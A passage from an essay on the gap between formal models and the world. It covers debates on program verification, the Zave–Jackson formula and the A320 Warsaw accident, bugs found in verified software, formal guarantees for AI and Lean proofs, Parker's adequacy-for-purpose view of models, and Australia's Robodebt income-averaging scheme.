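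Smith applied the same limit to people. Human reasoning also rests on partial models, so he thought that a plan to have a person decide within seconds whether to "annihilate Europe" should cause as much unease as a plan to have a computer do it. People do not expect one another to be provably correct. They expect a soldier to interpret his orders, and a court martial may punish him for following an order to murder civilians. Smith suggested negotiating treaties that would slow the weapons down. His argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer a person to a machine. The people who assessed the alarm in 1960 did better than the warning system because they had time to think and knew where Khrushchev was, but a housing clerk with only the claimant's record and thirty seconds has neither advantage.

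### Two other attacks on verification

Six years before Smith's paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification would fail for lack of readers. On their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so nobody would correct it. They also noticed part of what Smith later described, that what people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. A developer of statistical software agreed in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He could not recall a case in ten years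 in which a proof of correctness would have been useful, and he distinguished errors in programming from errors in the specification.

The philosopher James Fetzer identified a different limit, between the program on paper and the electronics that execute it. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, about which people can prove things, whereas a program running on a machine is a physical cause. Knowledge of physical causes is always uncertain, so he concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. This gap is independent of the one Smith described between the designers' model and the world, so closing one would not close the other.

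Fetzer's article caused an uproar. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that he had invented the goal he attacked, because verification had never been meant to give an absolute guarantee. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aircraft accidents, pointed out in *Fetzer* (2019) that a specification may be logically equivalent to "true", in which case anyone can prove in one step that a real program on real hardware meets it. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the program.

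### The reply from applied mathematics

The mathematical logician Jon Barwise gave a more substantial answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought that both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. A theorem about a program's behaviour is a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer, and whether it also holds of the physical machine depends on how well the model fits. Fetzer had found a real gap, but the same gap exists whenever anyone applies mathematics to physical things. It is smaller for computers than for most of them, because engineers built the machines and understand how they work.

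Quoting accurately did not clear up the confusion. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote to complain that Barwise had left "in any given environment" out of the quotation. Barwise admitted the omission but replied that restoring the words would not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and Hoare's claim could be literally true only in the second sense.

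Barwise accepted both Fetzer's gap and Smith's, and thought Smith's was much wider. He distinguished program correctness, which is whether the machine carries out a given algorithm, from system correctness, which is whether it does the intended job in the world. Proving system correctness would require a reliable model of the surroundings and of the users, including what they believe about the program. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake". Many faults in working software come from situations its builders did not anticipate. He still regarded program verification as extremely useful, as long as the public understood what the proofs covered.

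Ladkin (1996) disagreed with Smith more directly in *Limiting Program Verification*, arguing that not every specification describes its subject through a simplified replica, as a wind-tunnel model does. Someone who says his jacket is red leaves out its size and buttons, but the statement is exactly true. A specification might likewise state true facts about the world and leave out the rest. Ladkin added an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If designers had access to the world only through their models, they could never compare the two, so they could not tell a model of an aeroplane from a model of a turnip. They can tell, so they must have some access to the world itself and can sometimes describe it directly.

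This is a good objection to Smith's remark that every abstraction does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". But a true description can still be a poor basis for action, as Ruth's accurate benefit record is. A warning system also needs rules that connect a kind of radar echo with a kind of object, which go beyond true statements about particular echoes. Such a rule may hold for years before the rising moon produces an echo that it misclassifies. Ladkin agreed that the requirements were the weak point for such systems, and claimed complete proofs only for certain others, such as programs that perform mathematical calculations.

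### Assumptions about the runway

Smith had imagined ordering a refrigerator by contract. The buyer specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, but does not think to exclude a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when the door opens. A buyer who puts a running toaster inside can also complain that the temperature is wrong. Every specification thus relies on assumptions about how and where people will use the product. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave engineers a way to write down such assumptions.

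A requirement, according to Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, is a relationship that people want to hold in the machine's environment. A specification is narrower. It mentions only what the machine and its environment share, such as the signal from a sensor, and constrains only what the machine controls. As Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained, a programmer can then build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. On her own website, Zave writes that where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing". Domain assumptions, which are claims about how the environment behaves, connect a specification to a requirement. With W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the condition is

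W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from what stands before it. Students now learn this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula in courses such as those that *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) describes.

The braking system of the Airbus A320 shows what the formula adds. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to destroy lift and slow the aircraft. Deploying them in the air would be disastrous. The simplified reasoning for the spoilers is as follows.

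- **R:** When the crew has armed the spoilers, they rise promptly after landing and never in flight.
- **S:** The armed spoilers rise if sensors show that the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or that the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **W:** After a landing, at least one of these conditions soon holds. In flight, neither does.

If W is true, a system that meets S will satisfy R. The first half of W was false on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, with a strong tailwind and well above the recommended speed. According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the pilots were leaning the aircraft to the right against the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. The left one registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.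 Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to count as compressed, and a separate account from the University of Bielefeld explains that the excess speed kept much of the aircraft's weight on its wings. The wheels did not reach the required speed either, because the tyres were sliding on water.

The pilots had set the levers for full reverse thrust five seconds before the left gear registered contact. Reverse thrust depended on the shock absorbers alone, so nothing happened until then, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took about another four seconds. Only 1,275 metres of runway remained when the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

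Even a flawless proof that the braking software met S would have made no difference. Relaxing S so that compression of one shock absorber was enough to raise the spoilers would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have made the second half of W less secure, because a single faulty sensor might then raise them in flight. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including the decision to land in a tailwind far above the permitted limit, and said that the design had also affected what the crew could do. W therefore also included the assumption that pilots would keep to the aircraft's limits. Ladkin dealt with human error by making the guarantee conditional on the operator doing his part. The logic still holds, but the guarantee does not protect passengers on a flooded runway if the operator fails to do so.

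The formula does weaken Smith's claim that a proof would not have exposed the moon. Suppose the designers at Thule had tried to prove R, "the system raises an alarm only when missiles are coming", from a specification about radar echoes. They could not have completed the proof without writing down the missing premise, that only missiles produce such echoes. Someone reading that premise might have thought of the moon. Ladkin found this kind of benefit in practice. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, he reported that turning the A320 manual's account of the brakes into formal diagrams helped him identify ambiguities and gaps.

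But designers can also hide an assumption in the meaning of a word. For nine seconds at Warsaw, one main landing gear had touched the runway and the other had not registered contact, so whether the aircraft had landed depended on what "landed" meant. A formal text needs a symbol for "landed", and someone has to explain in ordinary language what it stands for. No proof can check this explanation, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson, calls a designation.

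### Where the remaining faults were

If Smith was right, verified software should still fail, but mostly outside the part that the proof covers. Two research teams have looked.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can execute. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs in the language C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

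One of the compilers that Yang and colleagues tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. The wrong code that the tests exposed came from the part that reads the source program, which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert also sometimes generated an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's instruction format. The formal description of the processor left out this size limit on the assumption that a later tool would catch the error, which it did. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert in six years of processor time, though all the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages.

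*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) examines three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. By reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had verified, though such mistakes are common in unverified systems. One system relied on the false assumption that the network never delivers the same message twice, which is a domain assumption in Zave and Jackson's sense.

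Both studies support Smith about where to look for errors, but they also show how many errors a proof can remove. The compiler result would hardly have been possible if verification merely compared two equally doubtful texts. But compilers are an unusually favourable case, because they deal with programming languages and processors, which people designed and documented. Csmith compares compilers with one another, so it could never detect that a correctly compiled program pays Aisha the wrong rent. The distributed systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs in three of them do not give a failure rate for verified software in general.

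Engineers who use these methods commercially describe much the same limit. An engineer at Callen-Lenz, which develops flight controls for air taxis, explains in *Correctness by Construction* that the company proves that its finished code correctly implements the software requirements, and so needs far fewer tests. The requirements still have to suit the aircraft. Engineers can check the controls against a flight model, but that model is itself an abstraction, and an aircraft that follows its controls accurately may still handle badly.

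### World models for AI

Some AI researchers want to extend such proofs to systems that act much more widely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers combine a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the world (the world model), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. That last qualification, which the proposal states openly, is Smith's left-hand side. The world model has the role of Zave and Jackson's W and may include probabilities, so a guarantee could be an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of a promise that no harm will occur.

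In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) pointed out that a proof is about symbols. He doubted that anyone could build a model of the physical world, and supply it with data, in enough detail to support strong guarantees against the threats that matter most. The effect of a synthetic molecule on human bodies, for example, is far harder to model than a braking system. Defenders of formal verification can reply that a cautious model does not need every detail. An engineer can prove that a lift will not move while its doors are open without modelling the passengers, as long as the model allows for anything they might do.

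This reply works for lifts, where the dangerous states are few and a sensor can detect them, but it becomes harder to defend as the system's range of action grows. If the model allows for everything that people might do, the verifier will reject almost every useful action. If the modellers rule some behaviour out, they have made a domain assumption that may be false. Using probabilities does not avoid the problem, because a calculation that puts the risk at one in a million is only as good as the model behind it, and a model without the moon assigns no probability at all to a moonrise. In a 2019 book, Smith considered whether systems that learn their own descriptions from data are less exposed to this argument.

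### When the target is mathematics

Smith thought that the relation between model and world was "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics, whose subject matter already consists of abstract structures. If proofs can establish everything claimed for them in any field, they should do so in mathematics. Mathematicians now write many proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that checks every step. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that nobody would read long formal verifications, but this matters much less with Lean because nobody needs to read the steps.

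Someone has to read the theorem, because Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the theorem means in words. Smith's programmer had the same problem with the number 14. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0 in the standard library. A careless author may therefore state and prove something different from what the textbook says. An author who accidentally writes contradictory assumptions can prove anything from them, and the proof will be valid but worthless, like Ladkin's proof that a program meets a specification that requires nothing.

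Formal statements often fail to match the problems they are meant to express. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof checker, and judged 25.3 per cent of the translations perfect. Models have improved greatly since then, but part of the difficulty lies in the human-made benchmarks used to test them. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) re-examined a standard set of competition problems that people had stated in both English and Lean, and found that the two statements did not match in more than half of them.

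Researchers had reported success rates of up to 97 per cent for translating problems into Lean and 69 per cent for proving them once translated. If those figures were reliable and independent, a system that did both should solve about two-thirds of the problems. In their main experiment, Ospanov and colleagues ran the whole sequence, starting from the English, and the best result was about 36 per cent. Mismatches between the English and formal statements accounted for a considerable part of the shortfall. Some of the formal versions were easier than the originals, so a system could earn credit for proving them without solving the intended problem.

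The question became pressing on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The warning is right, but a manuscript with a Lean proof can also mislead its readers if its formal statement is not the theorem named in the title. Mathematicians will have to compare the two and check every definition on which the formal statement depends. This is the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, applied to statements instead of proofs.

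In mathematics, a formal proof still leaves people with much less to check, because a theorem that takes a hundred pages to prove may take three lines to state. Administrative software lacks this advantage. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specifications of working systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and noted that the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. Someone who wanted to know whether a proof about the payroll program guaranteed the right wages would have to check every rate, and then find out whether the rates covered every employee.

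## Judging a model by its purpose

A payroll program with 3,000 rates of pay still leaves out almost everything about the people it pays, such as whether they like their jobs. These omissions are not a fault, because they do not affect anyone's wages. Many philosophers of science hold more generally that an omission counts against a model only if it interferes with the model's intended use. On this view, Smith's gap between model and world is real, but nobody can tell whether it matters without knowing what the model is for.

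### What makes something a representation

Smith found the relation between model and world unexplained. Philosophers have offered several theories of it, but these do not all address the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* identifies at least five problems of scientific representation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, the one that has received the most attention is what makes one thing a representation of another.

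A good account of what makes something a representation has to allow for misrepresentation. The housing office's record puts Aisha's rent in the wrong district, but it is still a record of Aisha. If a record had to be accurate to represent someone, an inaccurate one would represent nobody, and we couldn't say whom it was wrong about.

Ronald Giere answered that a scientist uses a model to represent part of the world by claiming that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. The wooden car in the wind tunnel is similar to the real one in shape, and nobody claims that it is similar in weight. A model misrepresents its target if the claimed similarity does not exist. Similarity alone is not enough for representation, since two cars from the same production line are very similar and neither represents the other. Giere therefore included the user and the user's purpose in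 his account.

Bas van Fraassen emphasized structure, the pattern of relations among a thing's parts. In his view a theory succeeds if the patterns that scientists find in their measurements fit inside one of the theory's mathematical models. Kelvin's tide predictor suits this idea well, because its pulleys share a pattern of movement with the sea and almost nothing else. But van Fraassen didn't think shared structure was what made something a representation. He held that nothing is a representation unless somebody uses it or takes it as one. This allows a model with the wrong structure to still represent its target, just as a caricature can distort a politician's face on purpose and still be a picture of him.

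Mauricio Suárez required less of a representation. It has to point towards its target and allow a competent and informed person to draw specific conclusions about that target. The conclusions may be false. A clerk who wrongly concludes from Aisha's record that she pays rent in her father's district is still using the record as a representation. Critics complain that this doesn't explain why some models lead people to true conclusions and others do not.

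Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, argued that both the resemblance view and inferentialism are inadequate. They defended their own account, DEKI, which stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A city map illustrates all four. The map denotes the city and exemplifies some of its own features, such as a four-centimetre gap between two dots. A key converts those features into others, so at a scale of 1:100,000 four centimetres becomes four kilometres. The reader then imputes the converted feature to the city, and the map misrepresents the city if the two places are not four kilometres apart.

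DEKI is the most helpful of these accounts for finding the fault in an encoding. Aisha's record denotes the right person and gives her correct postal address, so someone who checked it against her letters would find no mistake. The fault is in the office's key, which converts "gets her letters here" into "pays for housing here".

All these accounts let a representation be wrong, but none settles how wrong a model can be before people should stop relying on it.

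### Adequacy for purpose

Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, identified a problem with "confirming" a model by comparing its results with observations. Scientists usually already know that some of a model's assumptions are false, so it makes little sense for them to ask whether the evidence shows the model to be true. If they still think they have confirmed it, they may trust other results from it that do not deserve trust. Parker proposed that they test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

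Under her definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose on one occasion if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. How likely they need to be depends partly on what is at stake. If two mistakes cancel out in March and the housing program pays Aisha the right amount, the program is adequate for that payment. An office deciding whether to rely on the program needs to know whether it is adequate in a context of use.

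Parker illustrated what a context includes with a computer model of storm surges on the American coast. The purpose, P, is to predict whether the sea at certain places will rise above hazardous levels within 48 hours. The users, U, are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center. The method, W, is their forecasting procedure, and the circumstances, B, include a climate like today's and electricity for the computers. The hypothesis is that the model jointly suits the target, T, and U, W, B and P.

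A model can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with how well it describes its target. Its equations may be very accurate but too complicated to give its users the explanation they wanted. A delicate classroom device may stop working because the building vibrates. A forecasting model may contain an idealization that amplifies the errors its users commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions. The same model might work well if they estimated those conditions differently, so which false assumptions are acceptable depends on the estimation method too.

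One of Parker's real cases is a study by Haasnoot and colleagues of water policy in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. Their model had to give reasonably accurate results about floods and droughts and run fast enough for planners to explore many policies within a five-year programme. They also considered it an advantage that the people affected could understand and adapt the model. A more detailed model that took a month to run would have represented the delta more faithfully but been less useful to the planners.

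### Adequacy is different from accuracy

Someone who measures a model's overall closeness to its target can check it one feature at a time and count every error against it. But a model can be adequate for its purpose despite errors, if they cancel out or if users correct for them afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases. So we often can't say how closely one part of a model should match observations without a hypothesis about how the model manages to be adequate. Quite different models can also be adequate for the same purpose. In Parker's example, two scientists want to know whether a new drug works better than an old one. One uses animals and the other simulates the drug's molecules, and both may get the right answer.

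The same model can also be good enough for one question and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper, describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight or excluded them when estimating future warming, but kept them for estimating certain other quantities. A single score for how closely each model matched the real climate would not have shown why they treated the same models differently for different estimates.

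Critics may feel that this approach means blaming a faithful model for its users' failings. Parker answered that the verdict applies only to the model in that use. The best remedy may be to train the users or change the method rather than the model. She also accepted that accurate models are desirable for many scientific purposes, and that accurate description can itself be the purpose.

### How to test a hypothesis of adequacy

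An evaluator can begin with how the model is built. If a climate model contains no ocean currents, the evaluator can tell without running it that it is inadequate for learning how currents will change. The evaluator can also test components separately, for instance by requiring one to stay within 5 per cent of measured values, though a large error in one component does not count against the model if another component reliably offsets it.

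Direct testing means trying the model in a sample of the uses that matter. For example, an engineer can check whether a model predicts a wind farm's output accurately enough by comparing many predictions with the electricity produced. The test is more informative if the sample is large and includes hard cases as well as easy ones.

Often a model cannot or should not be tested directly. Before a reactor leaks, engineers need to know whether they can predict where the radioactive material would go. They can test the model indirectly on other materials that spread in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success gives only weak support. The Rhine researchers could not wait until 2100 to test their model, so they checked whether part of it correctly placed past water levels in important lakes above or below the threshold for damage, and whether raising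 the model's dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible.

Parker admitted that nobody has a settled method for combining such evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues answered yes to a series of questions about their model and concluded that it was fit for purpose, but they didn't explain why those answers together were enough. In a later handbook chapter with the same main title, Parker (2024) listed further obstacles, including scarce observations and opaque models.

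### When a record is enough to decide

For decisions about individual cases, part of this can be stated exactly. Let s and t be two situations, r(s) the record of a situation in the encoding, and d(s) the decision that would be right for it. A formal rule, meaning a fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same input, can decide every case correctly from the record only if

whenever r(s) = r(t), also d(s) = d(t).

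A rule that uses only the record can be correct in every situation if and only if situations with the same record call for the same decision. If two situations share a record but call for different decisions, the rule treats them alike and gets at least one wrong. Otherwise, a correct rule exists, because someone could in principle list every record with the decision that fits it.

The condition also gives a lower limit on errors. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have identical records, and that the office should grant 940 of the applications and refuse 60. A fixed rule that uses only the record must decide all 1,000 the same way, so it makes 60 errors if it grants them all and 940 if it refuses them all. Granting each application at random with probability p does no better, because the expected number of errors is 60p + 940(1 − p), which is never less than 60. In general, the minimum for a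 record is the number of cases with that record whose correct decision differs from the most common one, and the minimum for a whole caseload is the sum of these numbers over all distinct records.

The 60 are misfits, cases in which something the encoding leaves out should have changed the decision. Neither a better algorithm nor more records with the same fields would reveal them. A clerk who looks only at the screen would miss them too, but one who phones the shelter could find them.

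Adding a field to the records reduces the number of errors only if it leads the office to decide some cases differently. Suppose a new field splits the 1,000 applications into a group of 900, where 10 deserve refusal, and a group of 100, where 50 do. The records are more complete, but the office still makes at least 10 + 50 = 60 errors. If the field instead separates 70 applications, of which 50 deserve refusal, from the other 930, of which 10 do, the office can refuse the 70 and grant the rest. It then makes 20 + 10 = 30 errors.

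With this condition, defenders of incomplete models can state their claim precisely. The housing office's records omit both a claimant's religion and the danger Ruth is in, but only omitting the danger violates the condition, because only the danger calls for a different decision.

The limit gives every error equal weight. If the office regards a wrongful grant as more than about sixteen times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing all 1,000 is better by its own standard, since 940 divided by 60 is a little under 16. The calculation also assumes that there is a right decision for each applicant, which people may dispute.

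### Summaries in statistics and machine learning

Statisticians have used a related idea, sufficiency, since the 1920s. A summary of some data is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if the probability of the full data, given the summary, does not depend on θ. Anyone who has the summary can discard the rest of the data and still learn just as much about θ. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate its chance of landing heads. If the tosses are independent and the chance never changes, the number of heads is sufficient. Five heads followed by five tails is as probable as alternating heads and tails, whatever the chance of heads. But someone who suspects that a cheat swapped the coin after the fifth toss also needs the order, which the summary omits. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on the question and on assumptions about how the data arose.

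Machine learning researchers met the problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). The program's surroundings may have too many states for it to learn about each one separately, so researchers group states together, which they call state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings earlier definitions of state abstraction into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five of them.

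The strictest of them groups two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in both. Even the loosest satisfies the condition above, so the encoding can express a correct rule. But Li and colleagues showed that a program that learns from the groups alone may never find that rule, because states with the same best action can have very different futures and the program learns from a mixture of them.

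Exact grouping is of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, as with people. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) therefore studied grouping states that are merely similar, and proved limits on how much reward the program can lose as a result. This is adequacy for purpose in mathematical form, with a tolerance for error. But the purpose is whatever reward somebody wrote into the task, and a small loss of total reward may still fall entirely on a few cases.

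### An average that was not enough

The Australian government made a very expensive mistake when it took a summary that suited one purpose and used it for another. Its tax office holds figures for people's yearly income, and income tax depends mainly on that total. Unemployment and student benefits, however, depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, in what became known as the Robodebt scheme, the government used the yearly figures to look for people it had overpaid in benefits.

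An example with invented figures shows how this went wrong. Dan earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the next 13, during which he draws a benefit of $700 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above $150 in a fortnight, until it reaches zero. Dan earns nothing while he is claiming, so $700 is the correct amount.

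Dan's income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. Someone who earns $1,000 in a fortnight is $850 over the limit and loses half of that, $425, so the benefit would be $275. By this calculation, the government overpaid Dan by $425 in each of 13 fortnights and he owes 13 × $425 = $5,525, when he actually owes nothing.

Suppose that Priya earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed for the same 13 fortnights as Dan, and reported no earnings. She really does owe $5,525. Her yearly income, benefit payments and reported earnings are the same as Dan's, but the correct decision is different, so a rule that uses only those figures can't be right about both of them. A rule that also used their payslips could tell the two cases apart.

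The average fails partly because the benefit rule is not linear. Suppose Dan had been claiming for the whole year. He should have received $700 a fortnight while he earned nothing, and no benefit while he earned $2,000 a fortnight, for a total of $9,100. The average gives 26 × $275 = $7,150, so he would still face a false debt of $1,950. If the benefit fell by the same amount for every dollar earned, with no exempt first $150 and no floor at zero, the errors in different fortnights would cancel and the average would give the correct yearly total.

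The other $3,575 of Dan's debt arises because he claimed for only half the year. The calculation moves wages from the months before his claim into the months of the claim, which would produce a false debt even under a linear rule.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. A claimant who earns nothing in one fortnight and $300 in the next is entitled to $700 and then $625. Averaging the income to $150 a fortnight gives a benefit of $700 both times, which misses a $75 overpayment. The method was therefore unsound even if the government's only aim was to get its money back.

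### The real scheme

The Federal Court's June 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) describes how the scheme worked. Officials compared the averaged income with what each person had reported and required the person to explain any discrepancy. If the explanation did not include enough information, or none was given, the government declared a debt. It then collected the money by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them.

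The scheme depended on the domain assumption that people on benefits earned steadily all year. Few did, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who examined government data for the official inquiry. Among people on youth payments who had earnings, fewer than 3 per cent earned a stable amount over the year. The figure was about 5 per cent for the main unemployment benefit and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Among people whose earnings varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when they earned over $200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Successive governments had encouraged irregular earnings by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to persuade claimants to take casual and part-time work.

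The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. According to passages that Beach quoted, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. In another passage, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the Commission criticises officials for assuming that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked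 it to at least three suicides.

The government has settled the resulting class action twice. In 2020 it agreed to refund or cancel the unlawful debts and to pay $112 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021. Documents that the Royal Commission uncovered then led claimants to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. No court tried that allegation. The parties reached a new settlement, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved it and set aside the earlier orders. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government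 at more than $2.4 billion.

Claimants whose money the government took can accept a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the litigation has gone to the appeal court over its own payout. In September the government announced a law to stop the compensation from counting as income and possibly reducing recipients' benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

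Robodebt clearly supports Parker's view in one respect. A check of the tax office's figures could have found them correct to the cent. They were adequate for calculating tax, and might also have been adequate for choosing which claimants to contact, if officials had then obtained payslips before claiming a debt. But they were inadequate for deciding who owed what, and anyone could have seen this from how the method was constructed, with no more arithmetic than Dan's case requires.

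### Disputed purposes

A critic can ask whose purpose counts. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. An official who wanted only to recover money might have called the method adequate after the first few hundred million dollars, but Dan would have disagreed.

Parker answers that evaluators must first establish the purpose, and that a purpose can include constraints on how people achieve it. "Recover overpayments" properly means recovering them from people who were overpaid, and by that standard the method was bad from the start. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that scientific assessment should openly include goals that philosophers have usually placed outside science. An office would then have to write down how many false debts it was prepared to accept for each true one, and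 others could object to the number.

This brings the dispute into the open but cannot settle it. Parker's relation includes the model's user but has no separate place for the person the model describes. A decent evaluator can include Dan's interests in the purpose, but the definition does not require it. Parker's defenders can reasonably reply that her account covers what makes a model good, not how people should be governed, and that a model may be adequate for a purpose nobody should have. In that case, showing that a model is adequate is only part of justifying its use on people.

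The words "very likely" raise a similar difficulty. A program that correctly decides 940 cases in every 1,000 may count as adequate when the context is all applicants, but fail nearly every time when the context is only people without a home. Whoever chooses the context can therefore hide a group's poor results in a good average. Within Parker's framework, the remedy is to test adequacy separately for each group that might fare differently, but someone has to identify those groups first.

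### Purposes that drift

People also use data for purposes that nobody had in mind when collecting it, as happened with the tax records. Parker's definition handles the simplest version of this well. A new use is a new context, so success in the old context may be little evidence of success in the new one. Bokulich and Parker (2021) extended the approach from models to data in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*. They treat data, too, as representations that people should judge by their fitness for particular purposes.

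Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that judging a model by its purpose can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use it. Her example is microbiome research, in which scientists use computers to study communities of microbes. Producers who do not know how their data will be used cannot test whether it suits that use, and users may not know enough about how the data was produced to test this themselves. This is a serious problem for machine learning because developers often train systems on material that other people produced for other purposes.

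One reply is that producers can still record what they know. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that state what a trained model is for, which uses its developers advise against, and how well it performs for different groups. They put the idea of adequacy into practice, though a card helps only if the next user reads it. Parker's own framework also allows an evaluator to study how accurately a model represents various features first, and to work out later which purposes it suits. This concedes some value to accuracy, since a description that is right in many respects is more likely to suit a new purpose. Even when a measurement is used for its original purpose, social researchers worry about its construct validity, which is whether it captures the concept it is named after.

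### Learning too late

The most practical objection is that people may discover that a model is inadequate only after it has hurt someone. Climate modelling is an extreme case, because nobody can check a prediction about 2100 in time to act on it. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that evaluators should stop asking whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes within stated margins, and instead ask whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replied that showing what is possible is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. She recommended settling for an easier purpose wherever evidence for the harder one is missing. A benefits office, for example, could use a program only to select files for a clerk to investigate, until somebody has shown that the program can decide them.

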